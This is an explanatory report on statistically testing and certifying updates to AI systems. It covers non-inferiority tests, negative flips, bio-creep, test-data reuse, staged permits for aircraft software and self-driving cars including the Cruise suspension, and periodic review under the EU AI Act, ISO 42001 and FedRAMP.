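An advance change plan relies on its tests to stop bad updates. But a test covers only a sample of cases, so a worse model can pass by luck and a better one can fail. The developer and the regulator have to agree beforehand on the largest decline in performance they would tolerate and how sure they need to be that the new version stays within that limit.

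### Non-inferiority testing

Suppose the company behind the hospital triage model runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past visits. The old version ranks 900 patients correctly and the new one 895. An ordinary significance test assumes that the two are equally accurate and measures the evidence against that assumption. The difference here would not be significant, but this is weak evidence that the new version is as accurate, because a test on few enough visits would show no significant difference between almost any two models.

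A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the developer has to disprove it. Medical researchers use such tests for treatments that are cheaper or easier to take than existing ones, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies them to prediction models. If d is the new version's accuracy minus the old one's, and Δ is the margin, the largest loss anyone would accept, the two hypotheses are:

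H₀: d ≤ −Δ (unacceptably worse)

H₁: d > −Δ (not unacceptably worse)

As Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain, the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference must lie above the margin. With a 5% error rate, the company accepts the update only if:

(measured difference) − 1.645 × (standard error) > −Δ

Suppose the new version corrected 45 of the old one's mistakes and made 50 new ones. The measured difference is −0.5 percentage points and the standard error is about 1 point, so the lower end of the confidence interval is −2.1 points. The update fails if the margin is 2 points and passes if it is 3. With the same proportions in 4,000 visits, the lower end would be −1.3 points and the update would pass with either margin.

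*Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes a method for setting the margin, taken from the FDA's 2016 guidance on drug trials. Researchers make a cautious estimate of how much the existing drug improves on a placebo, and typically require the new drug to keep at least half of that benefit. By the same method, if the old triage model puts at least 6 more of every 100 urgent patients in the top group than nurses would on their own, the margin could be 3 percentage points.

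That margin seems too generous for a software update. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the margin as a loss that is acceptable given the new treatment's other benefits, such as lower cost. If an update has no other benefits, the hospital can keep the old version. Even among drug trials, the review *Non-Inferiority Trials* found that only about half justified the size of their margin, though nearly all stated one.

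A stricter rule requires an improvement. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulates a team that replaces a model only when 95% confident of a gain of at least 2 points. This rule would avoid pointless updates, but it would also block a version that is equally accurate and fixes a security hole.

### Negative flips

Now suppose the company has a better update, which raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on the same 1,000 visits:

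| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 850 | 50 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 | 30 |

The lower end of the interval is now +0.2 points, so the update would pass even with a margin of zero. Yet the new version gets 5% of all patients wrong whom the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, introduced the name "negative flips" for such cases, and defines their rate as:

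negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the cases the old version got right, which would make the rate here 5.6%. They measured it for five updates to small open language models. These are their results on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test:

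| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Share of right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% |

The change in accuracy is a very poor measure of how many right answers were lost. The loss rates are so high partly because the old models got only 28% to 42% of the questions right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. On school mathematics problems, most of which Qwen 2.5 could solve, the update to Qwen 3 lost only 2.6% of the older model's right answers. All of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to loss rates in those models.

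Some flips are also noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model version 2,000 questions, ten times each. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 306 questions reliably improving and 254 reliably getting worse. Randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many losses, so the evidence for the losses is weaker than for the gains. In a separate comparison of Llama versions, about a quarter of the changes seen in a single run were not reliable over ten runs. A developer who counts flips should run each case several times.

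Forbidding negative flips altogether would be a mistake because it would block almost every update, including very good ones. But it matters which cases flip. If 100 of the 1,000 patients are over eighty, and this group has 20 of the 50 losses but only 5 of the 70 gains, its accuracy falls by 15 points while overall accuracy rises by 2.

A decline that large is easy to see, but ruling out a small one takes far more data. If only one of the two versions is correct for 12% of patients, as is the case here, the company would need about 800 patients aged over eighty to pass with a 2-point margin, even if it measured no change. With only 100, an equally good update would usually fail. A company that wants to protect ten subgroups may therefore need thousands more cases, or wider margins for the small groups.

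Another idea is to keep the old version running and send it the cases that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases in three settings. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one, didn't change in another and rose by 1.8 in the third. The results were mixed because the old version got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right.

### Bio-creep

If a test accepts updates that are slightly worse than the previous version, a model can get much worse over a series of updates that all pass. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how this could happen with medical software.

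In the simulations, a manufacturer repeatedly proposes new versions of a model that detects a disease. An update is acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity is more than 5 percentage points worse and at least one is better. The policies differ mainly in which earlier version they compare the update with.

The first simulation ran for 200 rounds. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Each step was acceptable by itself, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. The second simulation ran for 100 rounds. The proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

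| Policy | Rule | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Accept everything | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Compare with every approved version, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
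| BABR | As BAC, but allow more risk after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, Reset approved about nine updates and lost 7 points of sensitivity, while Baseline approved about one. After two of these steps, a model is worse than the original on both measures, so it fails the requirement to be better on one. Comparing each update with the original therefore reveals a decline that is too small to notice from one version to the next.

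However, the second simulation shows that a fixed baseline isn't enough. The original model was weak, so under Baseline an improved model could lose much of its improvement and still pass. Comparing each update with every approved version protects both the original standard and later gains. The FDA's advice to compare each update with both the original and the previous version is simpler and provides most of the same protection.

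The stricter policies also delay good updates. In another simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under BAC and 77.1% under Reset. The researchers concluded that BAC and BABR could not limit errors indefinitely without greatly delaying good updates. They suggested one possible solution, in which experts carry out a full review every couple of years and manufacturers use an automatic policy in between. Because the manufacturers were simulated, the study shows that bio-creep can happen but not how common it is.

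### Repeated testing

Even with the right baseline, a developer who tests enough bad updates will eventually accept one by chance. Suppose a company proposes twenty harmful updates, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

A company that retrains its model every night could run twenty tests in three weeks. The chance of accepting at least one harmful update in that time is usually lower than a 5% error rate on each test would imply, because most updates aren't harmful and a very bad one has much less than a 5% chance of passing. The chance is also lower if harmful updates tend to pass or fail together.

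The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With twenty tests, each can have an error rate of only 0.25%, which keeps the total chance of a mistake below 5%. But to keep the same 80% chance of accepting a good update, the company needs a little over twice as much data for each test.

The same problem can arise within a single test. If a developer checks the results after every few cases and stops as soon as the update passes, the update gets many chances to pass by luck. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a method that allows constant checking. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before seeing each result, bets against the hypothesis that the update isn't good enough. If that hypothesis is true, the bets don't favour the developer, so the chance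 of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often the developer checks.

The SOLD tool decides whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. It uses a second language model to guess which version answered each question correctly, then chooses which answers a person should check. If the guesses are poor, people have to check more answers, but the 5% limit still holds. On real updates tested with MMLU-Pro, checking answers at random without the second model took 5.4 times as many human checks on average. SOLD measures only the average change, so an update with many negative flips can still count as an improvement.

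### Reusing the same test data

A new test set for every update would be expensive, especially in medicine, where doctors may have to establish the correct answers. But a developer that reuses a test set learns something about it from each result and can adjust the next version accordingly, perhaps without meaning to.

Choosing the best of many versions has the same effect. Suppose a company tests 100 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 1,000 cases. If their scores vary independently, the highest will be about 92.4%. The company would then release that version as an improvement, although it is no better than the rest. Real versions of a model resemble one another, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller.

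*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that the only known safe approach had been to collect a new test set whenever earlier results influenced the analysis. It proposes a method that limits what each test reveals. Later methods add random noise to the results or round them, but *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) notes that those with mathematical guarantees need enormous datasets. Several of these researchers work at the FDA, and they wanted a method for the smaller datasets common in medicine.

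Their solution is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. The developer's next version can then depend only on the sequence of passes and failures so far. There is one possible first test, two second tests and four third tests, which makes seven for three updates and just over a million for twenty. An ordinary Bonferroni correction would have to cover all of them, so each update would need to pass a test with an error rate of about 1 in 21 million.

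The researchers propose two ways to make this less severe:

- **Recycling the error allowance:** when an update passes, the developer can use that test's share of the 5% on later tests. If the approval was correct, it used up none of the allowance. If it was wrong, the mistake that the 5% limit covers has already happened. A developer who expects every update to pass can put the whole 5% on the first test and pass it on each time, but a single failure then ends the sequence.
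- **Allowing for similar updates:** versions trained on much of the same data tend to pass or fail together, so twenty tests of them carry less risk than twenty unrelated ones. The developer can also describe a hypothetical series of updates in advance and get easier thresholds if the real ones turn out to be similar.

In their experiments, these methods kept the error rate within its limit and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

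The main practical problem is keeping detailed test results secret. A developer whose update fails will want to know which patients it failed on, and doctors will want to know how accurate the approved version is. Even the performance figures that the FDA wants on a device's label reveal far more than a pass-or-fail result would. An independent body could hold the test set and regularly replace some of the cases, but someone would have to pay for the new ones.

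### Showing that a failure is rare

An accuracy test on 1,000 cases says almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 10,000, because there is a 90% chance that the test won't include one. If p is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the developer needs enough trials to make that chance no more than 5%:

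n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 trials without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000. The 20,000 past visits in the triage model's original test would be too few even if the model had made no serious mistakes, since they could only show a rate below about 1 in 6,700.

After an update, the company may have to repeat the 30,000 trials, because it ran them on the old version. A hospital that sees 100 patients a day would need 300 days to complete them, so the company could never finish testing a model that changes every month.

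Software is easier to retest than a physical machine because the company can run the new version on all 30,000 recorded cases overnight. If the new version gives the same output as the old one on a case that was already checked, nobody needs to check it again. But this reuses the test set, so the evidence gets weaker each time the developer learns from the results. Replaying recorded cases also doesn't work when the model's decisions affect what happens next. For example, if a robot takes a different path, the old recording doesn't show what it would have met there.

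### What the test data leave out

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the system will handle. Random cases are a poor guide to failures that someone is trying to cause, because an attacker can search for the one input in 10,000 that works. They are also no guide to new uses. Even a large test of whether a model ranks patients correctly provides little evidence about whether it can safely send them home.

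Conditions can also change between testing and use. When Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a setting in which the better of two versions kept changing over time, BAC approved updates that looked good when tested but were worse on average. Sensitivity averaged 68.7% over the whole run, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same.

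A large test set can also contain less information than its size suggests. Patients at the same hospital share doctors, equipment and record-keeping habits, so their results aren't independent. Suppose a company tests its model on 1,000 patients from each of ten hospitals. Under the standard formula for grouped data, even a correlation of 0.01 between patients at the same hospital would mean those 10,000 patients provide only as much information as about 900 independent ones. To learn how an update will work elsewhere, the company would do better to add hospitals than more patients from the same ten.

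The old model may have influenced the outcomes that the company uses to judge the new one. If the old model moved a patient to the top of the queue and quick treatment prevented an emergency, the record may suggest that the patient was never seriously ill. A new version that puts the same patient at the bottom would then get credit for a correct decision.

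## Certifying a system in stages

Recorded test cases can't show how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has recorded. In staged certification, an authority therefore approves a limited use first, and the results then support an application for a wider one. For example, a hospital might run its triage model silently alongside the nurses' own ranking, then let the model order the queue while a nurse checks the order, and only later let it work unchecked at night. For each decision, the authority has to specify what evidence it requires, what use it will permit, and what would send the system back a stage.

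Software companies do something similar when they send an update to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. A gradual rollout also limits how many people a bad update can hurt. But the company alone decides when to continue, and it doesn't have to show the results to anyone outside.

### Four reviews of aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard that grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The FAA has traditionally checked software projects under the standard in four reviews, known as "stages of involvement".

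| Review | Evidence that goes in | What sends the project back |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans for writing, testing and controlling the software | The plans would not meet the standard |
| Development | Requirements, design and code, with links between them | Some code serves no stated requirement |
| Verification | Tests and their results | The tests miss a requirement or part of the code |
| Final | The finished version and a list of its known faults | The records don't match the version submitted |

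For less critical software, the authority may hold fewer reviews or delegate them. After passing any of the first three gates, the developer can continue work but not widen the software's use, since no paying passenger flies with it until the aircraft's design has final approval. These gates still help because a bad test plan is much easier to fix before anyone has run the tests. After approval, the developer analyses which results a change affects, and how much the authority sees in advance depends on whether the change is classified as major or minor.

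The verification review suits neural networks poorly. Tests of critical software have to run all the code, but a network's code is mostly a short routine that multiplies and adds, and its behaviour depends on the weights. Tests on a handful of images could therefore run every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

Engineers often draw the ordinary process as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, describes a W-shaped process that adds checks on the data, the training and the model as installed on the aircraft's computer. Suppose a company trains a network to find runways in camera images. If its data include no wet runways at dusk, the company should go back to collecting data even if the network passes every test, because test images from the same collection have the same gap. If the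 network works in the laboratory but misses short runways after engineers compress it to fit the aircraft's computer, the fault is in the installation, and the data may not need another review.

The installed model also depends on its chip. According to Flaherty, makers of graphics processors release a new design about every 18 months and often correct their driver software without telling anyone. Two chips sold as the same product can differ in timing. A supplier's unannounced change could therefore invalidate part of an aircraft company's evidence.

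*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds checks on machine learning and human use to DO-178C. The proposal is limited to Level D software, where a failure has only minor effects on the aircraft, and to models that don't learn in flight. Manual reviews and automated tests produce a score out of 100, and anything below 60 counts as insufficient assurance. Because the score is a weighted sum, good records could offset poor results in low light, the same weakness as in Ferrario's composite grade. A gate should instead set a minimum for each important quality.

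The researchers tried their method on an experimental system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. They call for recertification after significant updates, but their own system had no structured process for handling updates after certification, which lost it marks. Monitoring also showed that the system was encountering vehicles and conditions missing from its training data.

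Europe's rules for AI in aircraft are still being written. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these specifications to particular parts of aviation. It also took comments until August 12, 2026 on the third issue of its concept paper on AI. Neither the rules nor the third issue appears to have become final by early December.

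The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, has also taken a long time. A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), began work on it in 2019. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, but it is unclear whether that happened.

### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses gates that permit wider use of self-driving cars. Its rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reports that rules for driverless testing and public use followed in April 2018. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new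 version of all these rules that the state adopted on April 28, 2026. The table shows the main requirements for ordinary cars.

| Permit | Main evidence | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests under controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads, and a description of the safety case | Testing on any public road in the state, without charging passengers |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, with reports of crashes, hard braking and system failures | Testing in approved areas, hours and conditions, still without fares |
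| Public deployment | A further 50,000 test miles, and a safety case that covers the planned service | Use by the public in approved areas, hours and conditions |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage, up to 400,000 of which can be driven outside California. A car that always needs someone in the driver's seat can skip the driverless stage. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, testing permits last two years, but companies never have to renew a deployment permit, which allows the widest use.

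In autumn 2026, the California DMV listed 26 companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, six with permits to test without one, and four with deployment permits. These counts don't measure how strict the requirements for each permit are, since some companies may never have applied for the next one.

The rules may not last in this form. According to Inside Global Tech, the California Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court, and leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn them.

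### Which changes need fresh approval in California

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before making any of the seven changes listed in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a new geographic area
- different days or hours of operation
- a new make or model of vehicle
- removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in heavy fog
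- a top speed more than 15 mph above the one on the permit

The application must include an updated safety case, and the company must drive at least 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. Nuro, for example, has permission to deploy vehicles in two counties at up to 35 mph. In the same counties, it is testing driverless vehicles, including Lucid Gravity cars, at up to 45 mph. InsideEVs reported in 2026 that Nuro could not yet offer paid rides in the Lucid cars. A company can therefore be at two stages at once, which is sensible because experience with one vehicle is incomplete evidence about another.

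The rule measures speed increases from the speed in the permit rather than the current speed, so small increases can't add up unnoticed. But read literally, it still lets a company raise its vehicles' top speed from 35 mph to 50 mph without a new application, which roughly doubles the energy of a crash.

A larger gap is that a software update doesn't need approval unless it makes one of the listed changes. A company could retrain the network that recognises pedestrians and keep driving on the same streets under the same permit. The DMV can suspend a company for using undisclosed autonomous functions, but a retrained network may perform the same function and make different mistakes. The rules even require companies to update their software when safety calls for it, so the permit provides little information about the version currently in use.

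Fleet growth isn't on the list either. Suppose a fault causes a serious crash once every million miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A fleet of 10 cars would have such a crash about once every three years, while a fleet of 2,000 would have one every five days. The cars are equally safe in both cases, but the larger fleet can do much more harm before anyone understands the fault.

### How Cruise lost two of its permits

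On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the collision. The car then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to respond to those by pulling over rather than staying where it was. A mapping error contributed, because the car didn't recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

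On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The company could still test with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), so it went back two stages. The crash had happened under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned in its suspension order that the test cars might react in the same dangerous way (California DMV, 2023). A failure at a late stage can therefore undermine the approval for an earlier one. If regulators treat each permit separately, they may leave cars with the same fault on the road under a different permit.

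The DMV also objected to what Cruise had told it. At a meeting the day after the crash, officials saw a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, found that staff had played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings, but nobody mentioned it there. The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead. Regardless of intent, the DMV could not judge whether the car belonged at its current stage without facts that only Cruise could supply.

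Cruise corrected the software and issued a recall in November, but fixing the fault did not restore its permits. It had also paused all driving nationwide, including with safety drivers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

The 2026 rules let the DMV scale back a company's operations in smaller steps, by reducing its fleet, area or hours, or by requiring it to put a test driver back in the car. The DMV can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. To have a restriction lifted, the company must show how it has dealt with the problem, but the rules set no minimum number of new test miles. A company may therefore have to drive 25,000 miles to add a neighbourhood but none to return from a suspension, unless the DMV asks for them.

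### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

The EU, Japan and many other places, though not the US, apply UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, covers later changes to the vehicle's software. The authority first certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates, with a certificate that lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify which vehicles an update is meant for, check that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects any approved system or adds a function that was absent at approval.

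The regulation also links software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN, where the X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, for instance, so the software relevant to steering approval has an R79SWIN. If an update changes how the car keeps its lane in a way that requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority and give the software a new number. An update to the music player would not change the R79SWIN. An inspector can compare the number in the car with the one on the approval.

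California's list and Regulation 156 cover each other's gaps. The DMV asks where, when and how fast a car drives, but retraining the car's network doesn't trigger a review, while Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to work out which approvals each update affects. However, the manufacturer makes that assessment itself, and certifying its process doesn't show that it will get every case right. Entanglement makes the assessment harder, because retraining a network to recognise road signs may also change how the car reacts to cyclists.

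### Whether the evidence carries over to the next stage

Certifying a system in stages is useful because it produces evidence from real use while someone can still prevent most of the harm. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) reports over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. On those miles, the cars encountered road works, confusing signals and badly parked lorries that designers would not have thought to simulate.

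But the safety driver who makes the first stage safe also hides some failures. If a test car hit a pedestrian, the driver would presumably take over at once, so nobody would find out that the software was about to pull over with the person underneath. Cruise could have driven many more miles with safety drivers without discovering this fault. A developer has to look for such cases by replaying each takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done next.

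The mileage requirements are also far too small to reveal rare failures. By the formula for rare failures in the previous section, 50,000 miles without a particular failure show with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. US roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, and showing a rate that low would take about 240 million miles without a death. The miles may not all come from the current software either, since the rules don't require a company to drive them with one version. A company that drives 5,000 miles a month and updates the software monthly can pass the gate with a version that has driven 5,000 miles.

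Certification therefore depends mostly on the safety case, and engineers need a way to tell when that case has failed. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) suggests tying measurements taken in use to particular claims. For example, if a system misses a person in five successive camera frames, the claim that it reliably detects people is in doubt, and engineers must investigate and may have to change the design. Agreeing on such limits before a gate would make it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

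That matters because each stage makes it harder to stop. By the time a company applies for deployment, it has bought vehicles, hired staff and made promises to investors, and officials may not want to be blamed for closing a popular service. San Francisco had asked the Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV, to require proof of safety first and then expand the services incrementally. On the day of the Cruise suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023) repeated the city's call to reverse their "unlimited expansion". This doesn't prove that sunk costs influenced the commission. But a regulator that can only leave a service running or shut it down has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, so the DMV's new power to put a driver back in the car may be more useful than a higher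 mileage requirement.

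## Periodic review and monitoring between changes

Periodic review means reassessing a system on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has reported a change. California's deployment permits for driverless cars never expire, so if a company makes none of the changes on the state's list, there is no date by which its cars must be reassessed. Relying on reported changes can miss problems because a system's surroundings can change even when the system doesn't, as when COVID-19 more than doubled the share of patients who set off Epic's sepsis alerts. Small updates can also add up, and people miss changes or keep quiet about them.

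Google Flu Trends is an example of a model that got worse while in use. From 2008, Google used the volume of certain searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms, a week or two before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the real figure. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The problem got wide attention only in February 2013, when *Nature* reported that the estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes Google's engineers had made to a different product, the search engine, had contributed by leading more people to search for flu.

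The CDC published the correct figures every week, so anyone who compared them with the model's estimates could have spotted the error within months. But nobody had certified the model, and no rule required anyone to make the comparison or act on it.

### Certificates that expire

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. *Article 44* of the EU AI Act limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses listed in Annex III. The provider can ask for an extension of up to the same length, but the notified body must reassess the system first. Any supplements it issued for changes to the system lapse with the certificate.

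An expiry date works even if the provider has forgotten or hidden every change, because the provider needs a new decision to keep its certificate. It also shifts the burden of proof to the provider, who must show that the system still complies to get an extension, whereas a notified body must find something wrong to withdraw a certificate early.

However, four years is a long time for a model that its provider retrains every night. Expiry also doesn't affect most of the listed uses, such as hiring, because vendors assess those systems themselves and receive no certificate. Biometrics is currently the only listed use that needs outside assessors.

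For such tools, review between changes depends on the provider's own monitoring plan. Under the amended Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses start to apply.

Where a notified body is involved, it can act before the certificate expires. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. To check compliance, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management system, and it can visit the provider's premises and run more tests. The 2026 amendments extend these surveillance rules to AI in regulated products.

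### Audits of the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, relies entirely on audits of the organisation. A company can get a certificate showing that it has suitable procedures for assessing risks, approving changes and handling complaints. The certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a full audit before renewal and a smaller surveillance audit in each of the other years.

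Suppose the company behind the triage model has such a certificate and made 40 updates last year. An auditor might pick five of them and check that somebody analysed the effects, ran the required tests and signed the approval. The auditor would not normally run the model. If the tests were too easy, or left out patients over eighty, all five records could pass the audit even though the model had become worse for those patients.

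Such an audit is better at finding changes that nobody reported. An auditor who compares the software's release history with the company's list of approved changes will notice a version that appears only in the history. The audit is therefore a useful supplement to a product certificate, but it is a poor substitute for one. A buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a hiring tool's website learns something about the vendor but very little about the tool. For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires both an audit of this kind and a product certificate.

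### Continuous authorisation of government software

Before a US agency runs software, an official has to accept the security risk in writing. Agencies used to repeat the full approval process every few years. Under continuous authorisation, the approval stays in force as long as monitoring data support it.

FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US agencies, has similarly changed its rules on updates. *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers would no longer need the government's permission to improve their services. The old process had encouraged them to build separate versions for government customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the earlier rules required 30 days' notice before any significant change.

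FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the current rules, which certified providers must follow from January 2027, with some grace periods. The provider decides which type of change it is making.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle | Nothing beyond keeping records |
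| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal customers' data | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after checking the result |
| Certification class | Moving the service to a different class of certificate | Get a new assessment |

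The provider must record how it classified each change and show FedRAMP the records on request. For transformative changes, the rules recommend but don't require an outside assessor where a decision needs human judgement. In an emergency, the provider can make any change first and do the paperwork afterwards. FedRAMP can make a provider with a poor record wait longer or get approval in advance, as part of a corrective action plan.

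These rules suit security patches well, because a delay leaves a known vulnerability unfixed, but they are much less suited to checking whether a model still makes good decisions. FedRAMP takes its definition of a significant change from a federal standard, which requires that the change be likely to affect "the security or privacy posture of a system". If a veterans' hospital rented the triage model as a cloud service, the company could retrain it so that it ranked older patients less accurately without affecting security or privacy, and the hospital might not be notified.

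FedRAMP was never supposed to certify accuracy, so this isn't really a fault in it. Under the memorandum on AI from OMB, the White House budget office, accepting an AI system's risks is a separate decision from authorising the software it runs on. An agency therefore needs a second process for the AI, and would be mistaken to treat the security approval as evidence that the model works.

### Scheduled review of public decision systems

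Several frameworks for public bodies combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by changes. One is a voluntary framework that the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, published in March 2026. Its *Appendix H* recommends reassessing "substantial-risk" systems every year, and doing a full assessment immediately if any of five events occurs in between.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before putting a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels. Departments must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

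The April 2025 US memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess the impact of such AI before using it and update the assessment "periodically", as appropriate. According to ML Strategies (2025), a government-relations firm, the memorandum also requires ongoing monitoring of performance and harm.

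| Framework | On a schedule | After an event |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Criminal Justice | Yearly for substantial-risk systems | Changes to core functions, learning or decision logic; new uses or populations; poor performance; rights concerns; new laws or policies |
| Canada | Scheduled updates of the impact assessment | Changes in functions or scope |
| US federal agencies | Periodic updates of the impact assessment; yearly checks of waivers | Significant changes in the conditions or context of a system with a waiver |

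The Council's triggers are the broadest, because three of the five can apply even if nobody has changed the system or its use. If a tool that predicts who will miss a court date starts making systematic errors, those errors trigger a new assessment. The Council expects the vendor to conduct it, though, and advises agencies to discuss triggers and access to data with the vendor when negotiating contracts. A court that doesn't do this may be unable to get an assessment when it needs one.

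The US rules set a firmer review schedule for a waived impact assessment than for a completed one. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice, including the assessment, if following it would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must then certify every year that the waiver is still justified. A completed assessment has no fixed review interval.

### What US agencies did by the deadline

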